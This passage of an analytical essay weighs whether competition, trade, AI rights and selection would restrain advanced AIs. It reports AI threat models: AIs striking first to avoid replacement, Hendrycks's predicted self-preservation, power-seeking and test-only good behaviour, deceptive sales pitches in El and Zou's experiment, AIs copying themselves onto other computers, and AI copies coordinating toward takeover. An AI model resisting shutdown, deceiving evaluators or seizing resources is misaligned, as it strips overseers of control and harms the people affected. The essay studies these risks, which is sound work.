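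Competition authorities can break up cartels by letting the first member to confess escape punishment. They could try something similar with AIs by rewarding any that reported a plot. But the reward would have to be something the AI wanted and could expect to keep.

### Trading for 10 or taking 1,000

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky described an AI with the wrong goals that had just gained a decisive lead. It could share its technology and trade, which he valued at 10 units of whatever the AI wanted, or take over the universe and get 1,000. He expected it to take over, and asked Hanson whether he agreed that such an AI would do so if it had nanotechnology and nobody else did.

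Hanson replied that if "unfriendly" meant an AI that saw itself in a total war, of course it would fight instead of trading, but that Yudkowsky had not yet defined the word. When Yudkowsky pressed him, he said that he too would fight if he knew he was in a total war, and that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions. He mainly objected to the assumption that the AI could easily take the 1,000. He compared the AI to a person who shows that he means to squash an ant but has badly underestimated how the ant can respond.

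Competition can make an attack less attractive by making it likely to fail. But in Yudkowsky's example, peace is worth 10 to an AI and a successful attack is worth 1,000, so an AI that would get nothing if it failed should still attack whenever its chance of success was above 1 per cent. If it needed nine equal allies and had to share the winnings with them, each would get 100, and the chance would have to be above 10 per cent. The size of the prize therefore matters as much as the number of rivals, and deterrence would require success to be very unlikely or peace to be worth much more than 10.

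### Giving AIs something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. They aim to make peace between humans and AIs more valuable. They focus on AIs strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control but not to be sure of winning a fight.

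An AI today belongs to its developer, which can delete or retrain it. If the AI's goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent, the developer has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. An AI facing replacement would have good reason to strike first if it could reason about its situation. Threatening to punish it would not deter it, because it already expects to be shut down. A promise never to shut it down would not be credible either, since people would gain more by breaking it as better AIs became available.

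The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to fight, because after a fight the winner would control the courts or no courts would remain. Salib and Goldstein suggest many small deals instead. For example, an AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. A court could enforce each deal, and both sides would want the next one.

In their model, "humans" and "AIs" are two players, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. The numbers are invented and measure how much each player gets of what it wants.

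| What the players do | Payoffs without AI rights | Payoffs with repeated trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Without AI rights, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking is better for each player whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. With AI rights, each round of trade gives each player 3, and after 1,667 rounds each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful attack.

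Even with trade, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a player that expects an attack still does better by attacking, getting 1,000 instead of 0. If lasting peace is worth 6,000 to each player, it makes sense for a player to keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If peace is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17 per cent. Trade therefore helps, but the players still need some reason to trust each other.

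The result also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than present ones) and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each round is worth a fraction d of the one before, trade that goes on forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. An AI that valued each round 0.1 per cent less than the last would never get more than 3,000 from trade.

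The model also unrealistically gives the winner of a fight 5,000 only once, while trade keeps producing value. A real winner could keep using everything it seized. If an AI could earn 4 a round alone with all the resources, it would never prefer the 3 a round it got from trading with humans. The model assumes that humans add more than their resources would be worth without them, which is the most disputed point.

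Salib and Goldstein support their argument with studies of people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. Salib and Goldstein also cite a survey of research on trade and conflict between countries, which found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. In all these cases, though, the people on both sides had similar abilities, and neither side could easily replace the other's work.

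The model also treats all AIs as one player. The paper defends this by suggesting that the first very capable AI might consist of millions of copies with the same goals, and might crowd out investment in others. Under Hanson's wage rule, competition among AIs would push each one's pay down almost to its running costs, so each would gain very little from a contract and have little to lose by ending the peace.

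In the Quillette essay, Hanson drew a more cheerful conclusion from the same low wages. He argued that, as with ems, owners would give up almost nothing by freeing their AIs, and might lose nothing at all if free AIs worked harder. He thinks people should not enslave AIs that could plausibly resent it, and that the main danger is that fear will stop people from freeing them. He is right that owners would lose little by freeing their AIs, but the same low wages mean that freedom might do little to win an AI's loyalty.

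### What comparative advantage can and can't do

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could have something to sell long after AIs become better than them at every task. Their argument rests on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Under this principle, trade depends on how much of one thing each side has to give up to make another.

Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 20 inspections in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or 2 inspections. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 5 designs for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only half a design. If the person does 2 inspections for the AI and the AI gives the person 3 designs for each, both gain.

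| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Person's hour | 1 design | 6 designs |
| AI's cost of getting 2 inspections | 10 designs | 6 designs |

The principle guarantees that both sides can gain, but not how much. The AI could do the 2 inspections itself in six minutes, so it will never pay more for the person's hour than six minutes of its own time is worth. If the AI costs $2 an hour to run and anyone can rent another copy, those six minutes are worth 20 cents. The person would gain from the trade but still be unable to buy food.

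If computing power were very scarce, an AI's time might be worth far more than it costs to run the AI. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to hand their less valuable tasks to people. But high prices for AI work would encourage companies to build more chips and run more copies of the AIs.

Even the small gain might disappear. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that if comparative advantage alone determined who had work, nobody would be unemployed. People stay unemployed partly because employers have to train and supervise them, check their work and trust them. In the example, an AI that needed six minutes to explain the job and check the result would do better to carry out the inspections itself. He thought nobody who could think thousands of times faster than a person would spend what felt like a year explaining an idea, only to get a slow and probably wrong answer.

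Comparative advantage also does not rule out theft. It compares trading with working alone, and leaves out taking what the other side owns. Suppose a person's work is worth $1,000 a year to an AI, while the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth $10,000 a year to it. The AI gains more by taking the land and energy, unless somebody can penalize it for doing so. Yudkowsky (2024) made this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He wrote that comparative advantage did not save horses once there were cars, and did not lead European settlers to trade peacefully with Native Americans and leave them their land.

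The same essay disputes the hope that AIs would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. It argues that an AI that wanted as much energy as possible would not spare the Earth's sunlight just because it was a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. It compares this to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks for it, even though about $77 was the same fraction of his fortune of about $170 billion.

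The comparison also supports Hanson's argument, because Arnault doesn't take $77 from strangers either. The laws that protect their small savings also protect his fortune. In 2008 Hanson expected future beings to enforce limited property rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, "just to keep peace" among themselves. Even people who produced nothing would then have a tiny fraction of a vast income, which would be plenty to live on.

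But Hanson also said that future beings would not enforce a system that gave most of their income to a few survivors from the past. Yudkowsky asked him how a poor majority of AIs would get rid of such a system, and Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it. Hanson's prediction limits what he can promise the owners of today's wealth. If AIs could cancel people's large claims without endangering their own property rights, they might be able to cancel the small ones too. People would then be safe only if their claims were too small to be worth the trouble of taking.

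## Selection among AI systems as safeguard and as danger

Hanson expects rivals, customers and courts to restrain each AI. Over a longer period, competition also changes which AIs exist, because people copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. This selection might make AIs steadily more useful and obedient, but it might also favour AIs that deceive their owners or make themselves hard to switch off.

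### What selection needs

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must leave more copies than others. The conditions don't mention genes, so they can apply to products and software too. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of web browsers. People stopped using Microsoft's Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, while Google's Chrome spread. Microsoft's current browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

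| Condition | AI models | Running copies | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Companies train different models and release new versions | Copies of one model start out identical, but users give them different instructions, tools and memories | Companies differ in how they test and restrict their AIs |
| Inheritance | New models reuse the data, code and designs of earlier ones | Users save the set-ups that work | Companies keep their habits and imitate successful rivals |
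| Differences in success | Some models win far more users | Users run some set-ups millions of times and delete others | Some companies grow and others close |

Selection can't act on identical copies. If one model did all the world's work, selection could act only on its successive versions and on the ways people set it up. A market with many developers gives selection much more variety to act on. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, agrees with Hanson that there will probably be many AIs, and this is one of his reasons for expecting selection among them.

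George Price, a population geneticist, expressed the process as an equation, also in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is the amount of some trait an individual has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar means an average. The first term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures how far copies differ from their originals. With AI, buyers mainly affect the first term, by choosing which systems spread, and engineers mainly affect the second, by changing the next version.

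### Buyers as breeders

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote a reassuring argument that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos made in 2015. He wrote that a system that didn't do what people wanted would be "severely unfit and soon die out", while systems with even a slight edge in serving people would multiply. This is the same process as in Hanson's example of a taxi firm replacing a bad scheduler, but repeated across a whole market for many generations.

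Air travel shows that competition and safety can go together. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed helped bankrupt the airline. Hendrycks uses the same industry to argue for regulation, noting that the US aviation authority must approve new aircraft designs and that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in 20 years.

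Passengers and regulators probably both deserve credit for airline safety. But competition does little to prevent hidden faults or harm to strangers, whereas a plane crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers.

### How fast a corner-cutting type spreads

Suppose two types of AI are on sale. The careful type obeys the law even when this costs its user money. The corner-cutting type breaks the law when it expects to get away with it, so its users earn more and buy more copies. In this example, with invented numbers, the corner-cutting type starts as 1 per cent of all AI copies and its number of copies grows by 10 per cent a month, while the careful type's grows by 5 per cent.

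There are 99 careful AIs for each corner-cutting one at the start, so the corner-cutting type must gain 99-fold on the careful type to reach half the population. It gains by a factor of 1.10 ÷ 1.05 each month, so this takes

ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 99 months

| Time | Corner-cutting share |
|---|---|
| Start | 1% |
| 4 years | 9% |
| 8 years and 3 months | 50% |
| 16 years and 6 months | 99% |

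The share rises by only 0.05 percentage points in the first month, but by about 1.2 points a month when the two types are equally common. A regulator who waited for clear evidence of a problem would therefore face much faster change than one who acted at the start.

If buyers or regulators reduce the corner-cutting type's growth to 4 per cent a month from the beginning, its share shrinks towards zero, halving about every six years. But its numbers still grow, and after 99 months there are almost 49 times as many corner-cutting AIs as at the start. They disappear only if their growth turns negative. For a harm such as fraud, the number of dishonest AIs may matter more than their share.

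Enforcement could have the same effect as lower demand. If corner-cutting AIs would otherwise grow by 10 per cent a month, the authorities would have to find and remove 1 in 22 of them every month just to cancel their advantage over careful AIs. Careful AIs might also become corner-cutters. If retraining or new instructions converted 1 in 1,000 of them each month, corner-cutters would settle at about a tenth of the population even if they grew by only 4 per cent a month.

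### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks expects the corner-cutting type to win. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends this. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which lets them mate with the mothers sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. The definition is very broad. Hendrycks writes that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly, and by that standard a tractor that replaces farmworkers might be selfish too. AIs could therefore be selfish in his sense without disobeying anyone, so his conclusion is alarming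 mainly if more harmful traits spread as well.

Hendrycks defends the first premise by arguing that none of the ways in which helping others can evolve would protect humans for long. Animals return favours, but people would have little to offer much more capable AIs. Animals also help their relatives, and a gene for doing so can spread if r × b > c, where r is how closely related the two are, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. An AI would be almost perfectly related to its copies but hardly related to a person. Groups whose members help each other can beat groups whose members don't, but he expects groups made up only of AIs to beat groups that mix AIs and humans.

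He also considers the hope that cleverer AIs will be more moral. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs choose to act on them. An AI that wanted the greatest total pleasure might replace humans with machines that needed less space and energy.

These arguments leave out the fact that people can offer to make more copies of an AI they like. As long as people own the chips and decide which models to run, no other AI can do as much to help it spread. The first premise therefore depends on the second, that people will lose control of selection.

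Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to bring this about. Some firms will replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Others will stop checking an AI's work after months without having to correct it, then give it bank accounts, vaguer goals and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse will lose business to competitors. Later, AIs will design new AIs, and changes could come thousands of times an hour. In a war, commanders might accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their weapons if the alternative was certain defeat.

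He already sees a trend in this direction. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, and large language models acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted. Competition did reward performance over transparency in these cases, but a system can become harder to understand without becoming less obedient. A language model follows a much wider range of instructions than Deep Blue could.

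The harmful traits he expects include:

- **Appearing useful.** People reward an AI for answers they believe, so an AI that tells them what they want to hear may spread faster than one that corrects them.
- **Self-preservation.** A company is less likely to remove an AI that has become part of its daily operations than one it can easily switch off.
- **Power-seeking.** An AI with more money and influence can do more for its user, and can also make people keep using it.
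- **Deception.** An AI that behaves well only during tests will pass them.

At the extreme, he imagines AIs that can edit their own values. Those that came to value nothing except spreading would displace the rest.

Hendrycks proposes several partial remedies, to be used together. Developers could train AIs to weigh different moral views through a simulated parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be right. But an AI can also learn only to pass the test, much as Volkswagen built cars that polluted less during emissions tests than on the road. Developers could add an artificial conscience, which is a separate module that blocks harmful actions. They could also improve the tools for inspecting an AI's plans, though an AI might still sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe.

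He also wants AI to be regulated like aviation, and he wants an "AI Leviathan", in which many AIs band together against any that tries to dominate. The Leviathan is close to Hanson's hope that AIs will check each other. Hendrycks warns that it would be useless if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if its members colluded against people.

Hanson, Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs rights, partly so that the AIs have something to lose. But Hendrycks wants to withhold rights for several decades, because they would make it harder for people to weed out dangerous AIs. Both effects are plausible. Legal protection against deletion would give an AI less reason to rebel, but it would also take away people's main means of selecting against that AI.

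Above all, Hendrycks calls on companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure.

### Colonists and hobbyists

Hanson had described a harsh form of selection himself, 25 years before Hendrycks. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of colonists spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a while, then launches "seeds" towards more distant stars. Nobody can enforce property rights ahead of the frontier, so whoever reaches a star first keeps it. The average number of new colonies that a colony can found at the very front is

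G = R ÷ (C × A)

R is the wealth the colony has gathered, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey.

If a colony at the frontier could found two new ones, it could instead pull ahead by launching its seeds sooner or sending them further, though fewer would survive. Its descendants would then hold the frontier until others overtook them in the same way. This continues until G, the number of new colonies each colony founds, falls to 1, even if founding that one takes a million seeds. By then, the colonists at the frontier devote everything to speed, whatever the first colonists cared about.

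Hanson suggested that companies moving into new kinds of product might behave similarly. However, the result depends on a frontier without property rights, enough variety among the colonists, and enough time. In a later version, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson wrote that the mix of personalities would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. His optimism about competing AIs therefore requires law to extend to the places where they compete.

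Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked what competition might eliminate even if nobody used force. He imagined uploads that could buy mental skills from specialised modules. An upload might first pay a module to do its arithmetic, then pay others to put its thoughts into words and make its personal decisions. Uploads that still did these things themselves would be like people who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient uploads would outcompete them. The result might be great wealth and advanced technology, but nobody conscious to enjoy them.

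In his other scenario the workers stay conscious but have no time for anything except dull, repetitive work. The wage rule for ems shows how this could happen. If an em costs $2 an hour to run and spends a tenth of its time playing music, each hour of work costs its employer $2.22. The employer could instead pay $2 an hour for an em that never played. The first em would keep playing only if the music made it at least 11 per cent more productive when it worked.

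People dance, joke and give parties partly to show others how healthy, clever or rich they are, and Bostrom considered whether this motive might preserve such activities. He doubted it, because advanced minds might be able to prove their qualities using fewer resources, just as lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. He aimed to show that nobody has good reason to be confident that evolution will keep producing things people value, and did not predict either scenario.

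Bostrom thought a government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives. The market alone might not preserve these minds, even if they began with plenty of property, because others might steal it or their own descendants might stop caring about enjoyment. Each of them might also leave it to the others to pay for keeping their kind alive. If only one country paid such subsidies, it would fall behind its rivals, so he thought only a singleton could control evolution.

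### Are AIs more like dogs or wolves?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks concludes too much from this. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AIs are still domesticated, since people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition that includes breeding but draws conclusions that hold only for evolution in the wild.

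They also point out that technology evolves differently from animals. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, and engineers make large, planned changes instead of waiting for small, random ones. Such changes belong to the second term of Price's equation, so engineers can remove a harmful trait even while selection, the first term, is spreading it. But a company has little reason to remove a trait that helps its product sell, unless customers complain or the law requires it.

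An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the argument assumes what it needs to prove. For selection to cause the selfishness, it would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and acting against it. This is a good answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but it is weaker if training sometimes produces a little deception by accident, because tests could then remove the clumsy deceivers and leave the skilled ones.

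Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AIs could be dangerous. An army could breed AIs to kill, as people have bred fighting dogs that sometimes attack their owners. They also grant that engineers understand AI models much less well than they understand aircraft. Boudry and Friederich think this makes AI development more like traditional breeding. Breeders chose plants without knowing how genes worked, and sometimes a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous.

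They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs went feral, meaning that the AIs copied themselves without human supervision and competed for money and computing power. Boudry takes this danger more seriously than the better-known argument that almost any intelligent AI would seek survival and power because these help with almost any goal. He writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection is proven to produce selfish creatures, while the other argument rests on disputed assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation.

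### What simulated buyers rewarded

Selective breeding can produce the traits breeders want, but they can select only for traits they notice. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Similarly, buyers who can't check an AI's claims may end up selecting for persuasiveness instead of honesty.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who compared two messages at a time and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. A second method, which they call text feedback, also trained the model to predict what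 the audience thought of each message.

They tested the trained models on new products, candidates and stories, and used another AI, GPT-4o, to look for false or harmful content. The figures below are for the text-feedback method. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | False content before | False content after |
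|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Training also made both models' campaign statements more populist and their social media posts more likely to encourage unsafe behaviour. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was falsehood in Llama's social media posts, which fell while the posts became more popular.

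The changes look larger in relative terms. El and Zou report a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which is a rise of about 3 percentage points. The abstract also pairs some figures from different experiments. Its 6.3 per cent gain in sales comes from Llama trained with the simpler method, while its 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. With the simpler method, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 per cent.

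False claims can explain only a small part of Llama's success in sales. After text-feedback training, its win rate was 55.9 per cent, and 2.6 per cent of its pitches misrepresented the product. If half of those pitches would have won without the false claims, the claims added at most 1.3 points to the win rate. Most of the 5.9-point gain over 50 per cent must have come from better writing, or from exaggeration that GPT-4o did not count as false. A regulator might therefore be able to punish false claims without removing most of the reward for writing well.

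El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions written by the trained and untrained versions of Llama. The trained version won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, so the simulated buyers were a fair guide to real preferences in that task. But neither group had to use the product, whereas real customers can return goods, leave bad reviews and sue. A market with those penalties might reward honesty more. The experiment is good evidence that Hendrycks is right about AIs that merely appear useful, but it didn't test for self-preservation or power-seeking.

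### If AIs begin to breed themselves

Biologists took up the question in April 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper in PNAS on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they warned that such systems may soon emerge. The abstract, reposted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, cites programs that use evolutionary methods to search for better models and instructions, and agents that reward or deploy themselves.

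The paper distinguishes "breeder" settings, in which people control reproduction, from open "ecosystem" settings, in which they do not. According to the technology site Stuff, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely. They also think an AI might not have to wait for lucky mutations. It could work out which abilities it needed to survive and copy itself, then find the code for them, much as bacteria pick up useful genes from each other.

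Boudry replied in PNAS that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close this danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people can judge a very complex AI only by how it behaves and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Statistics support this concern. If an AI passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. It could still fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses.

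They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour. Exact copies would not evolve, because they would not vary, but an AI that can write code could alter its copies.

Their case for acting now is weaker. It relies on the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious harm. From this they conclude that governments must plan for the worst outcome that any expert considers possible. The declaration doesn't go that far, and the word "cost-effective" requires comparing the size and likelihood of the danger with the cost of preventing it.

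Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say regulators need something they can measure. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both a model and the system around it, including its tools and the agents it runs. This broad scope makes sense because parts that are harmless on their own can form an evolving system. A model that can't change itself might still evolve if other software altered its instructions, tested the results and copied the best version.

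In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, Paul Rainey and his colleague Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", like the two microbes that merged to form the first complex cells. Selection would then favour whatever helped the combination spread. Hendrycks had considered a looser partnership, like that between corals and the algae that live inside them, but he doubted it would last because AIs could work more efficiently without people, so those that escaped the partnership would tend to spread faster.

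Domestication also becomes harder to maintain as AI takes over more of AI research, because AIs may increasingly choose which new versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich argue that such AIs would plan their own evolution rather than submit to blind selection. That may be true, but selection planned by AIs helps people only if the AIs' goals match people's. Open-weight models are a more immediate problem, because anyone can copy and alter them and the developer can't recall them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose controls on replication, which would be easiest to apply to models that stay on a company's own computers.

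## Whether a world of many AIs would stay that way

Competing AIs can restrain each other only while there are several of them. Hanson's evidence about leaks, small innovations and close competitors supports his forecast that many organisations will have advanced AI at first, but those organisations could later conquer each other, merge or submit to a common authority. Both sides of the debate often treat whether there will be many competitors at first and whether there will still be many later as one question.

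Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of world with many AIs. In the "multipolar" scenario, a singleton is technically possible but politics or other factors prevent it. In the "ecosystem" scenario, a singleton is impossible. Hanson's world of laws, contracts and competing firms is closer to the multipolar kind, so it can last only while something keeps preventing a singleton.

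A singleton would probably be much harder to undo than a world of many AIs. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's blog, argues that a singleton would have the motive and the means to suppress new rivals, which means that many powers can become one but not the reverse. If that is right, competition can last indefinitely only if the yearly chance of a singleton forming keeps falling. If that chance stayed at 1 per cent, a singleton would more likely than not form within 70 years. If it started at 1 per cent but halved every decade, the total chance would never exceed about 14 per cent.

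### Copies that act as one

Carl Shulman's main objection to Hanson's competitive em economy was that copying makes it easy to build a cartel far larger and more united than any before. He raised it in comments from 2008 that appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

A company could scan a few clever people who shared an ideology and knew how to improve ems. Instead of the thousands of experts it might have hired, it would have millions of copies of these people, who all began with the same aims. They could buy up computers in several countries, make ems another ten times as efficient, and lobby governments around the world.

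Shulman thought a state could go further. A country with a large share of the world's computers could scan only people it trusted, and test their loyalty on copies, even if the tests destroyed some of the copies. Other copies would run its military robots and watch its population, which would make a revolt hopeless. Nuclear weapons would deter foreign attack, as they do now. Copies would also run thousands or millions of times faster than people, and would improve the technology until the country could control the rest of the planet.

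Loyal copies would also leak fewer secrets. Shulman pointed out that the Manhattan Project struggled to keep secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, while its security against the Nazis was better. Hanson relies on leaks to keep rivals close together, so a workforce with no sympathy for any rival would remove one of his main safeguards.

Hanson answered that profit-seeking projects would choose people who stayed sane as ems and could earn high wages, and that such people were unlikely to be fanatically loyal. He added that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. When Shulman persisted, Hanson compared his comments to paranoid rants and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. The economist James Miller said he did.

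Twins are a poor comparison for new copies of an AI, because twins lead separate lives while a new copy shares all its memories with the original. The comparison improves as the copies' experiences diverge, which Shulman proposed to prevent by regularly resetting them to a saved version. He also doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the technology to a private firm. Many forecasters now expect similar government involvement. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, in most scenarios where AGI arrives within a few years, either a single AI escapes control or governments nationalise AI labs or work closely with them.

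Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, defined a superorganism as a group of related ems who would each sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save an em when it was rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold. It would also stop loyalties from drifting, because no copy would run long enough to change.

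A superorganism could also escape the low wages that Hanson expects. Because its members share aims, they could limit the number of copies to keep the price up, and invest the profits in further improvements.

Superorganisms might be very hard to deter from attacking. Shulman imagined a country that could destroy its enemy with a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would consider that a catastrophe, but a superorganism could rebuild its hardware and restore its lost members from saved copies. In an Oxford talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument from ems to intelligent software in general.

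Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He observed that both evolution and human organisations produce strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. He also thought a group that kept restarting one saved em would innovate less. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge again, and the em that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

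Hanson thought property and contracts could provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. For example, an em could agree before its creation that it would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He accepted that copies of one trained em would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, which might make organisations larger, but he saw no reason why they would grow to cover the world.

His point about innovation is weaker for AI models than for ems. Language models already restart from a saved state, since each new session begins with the same trained network. A developer can also gather what copies have learned in thousands of different jobs and use it to train the next version.

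His doubts about unity have more support. About 500 of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident did not join the attack on Hugging Face. Users also give copies of the same model conflicting instructions. To form a cartel, the copies would need a common aim that overrode those instructions. That aim would come either from the developer's deliberate training or from training that went wrong.

### A second breakthrough

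Even if several powers survive the arrival of advanced AI, a later technology could give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom calls this a "second transition" in *Superintelligence*. If brain emulations came first, for example, the second transition might be the invention of a much more capable AI that didn't imitate the brain.

Hanson's arguments about leaks and small steps would apply to this transition too, but they would have to hold every time. Rivals might also have less time to react, because a short lead would be worth far more in an economy that doubled every month.

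A reader in *Superintelligence 17*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, suggested that poverty might prevent a second transition. If population growth and redistribution left everyone with almost no spare capital, nobody could pay for difficult research. But a single clan, company or government that had kept its savings could still pay for it, and would then have few competitors.

### Treaties and mergers

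The powers might also unite by agreement. Bostrom thought this would let them end arms races, test new AI designs without rushing, and guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living. Human states would gain from many such agreements too, but often fail to make them because they can't agree on how to divide the benefits or trust each other to comply.

Suppose two AIs are competing for 100 units of resources, a war would destroy 20, and the stronger AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning what is left. War is worth 48 units to the stronger AI and 32 to the weaker, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave the stronger between 48 and 68. But if each believed it had a 65 per cent chance of winning, each would expect 52 units from war, and no division of the 100 units could satisfy both. AIs that could inspect each other's forces might agree about the odds more easily than human governments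 do, and so might be better at avoiding war.

They would still have to divide the gains. Bostrom considered AIs that could bind themselves irrevocably and prove it to others. One AI might commit itself to rejecting any deal that gave it less than 99 per cent of the gains, leaving the other to choose between 1 per cent and nothing. But if the other had already committed itself to refusing unfair offers, they could end up at war. If the powers were ever going to reach an agreement, Bostrom saw no clear reason why bargaining would delay it for long. But he thought endless conflict was also possible, in which case a singleton might never form.

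Two AIs could go further and merge. *Paths to singleton* gives the example of an AI that controls 30 per cent of the pair's combined resources and surrenders without a fight. In return, the winner changes its goals so that it spends up to 30 per cent of the resources on what the loser wanted. The two could also design a new AI together and hand everything over to it.

Verification would be difficult for AIs like today's. People can't reliably read a model's goals from its billions of parameters, and the AIs themselves might not be able to either. An AI that showed a rival its parameters would also have to prove that it was running that version everywhere and had hidden no other copies. A failed merger could leave the more honest AI with nothing.

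Shulman proposed a way for superorganisms to enforce treaties without fully trusting each other. Each side would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run inside software that everyone could examine. The inspectors could send only short, public messages and would regularly be reset to an earlier saved state, so they could report violations without leaking military secrets. More powers could join until the teams policed the whole world.

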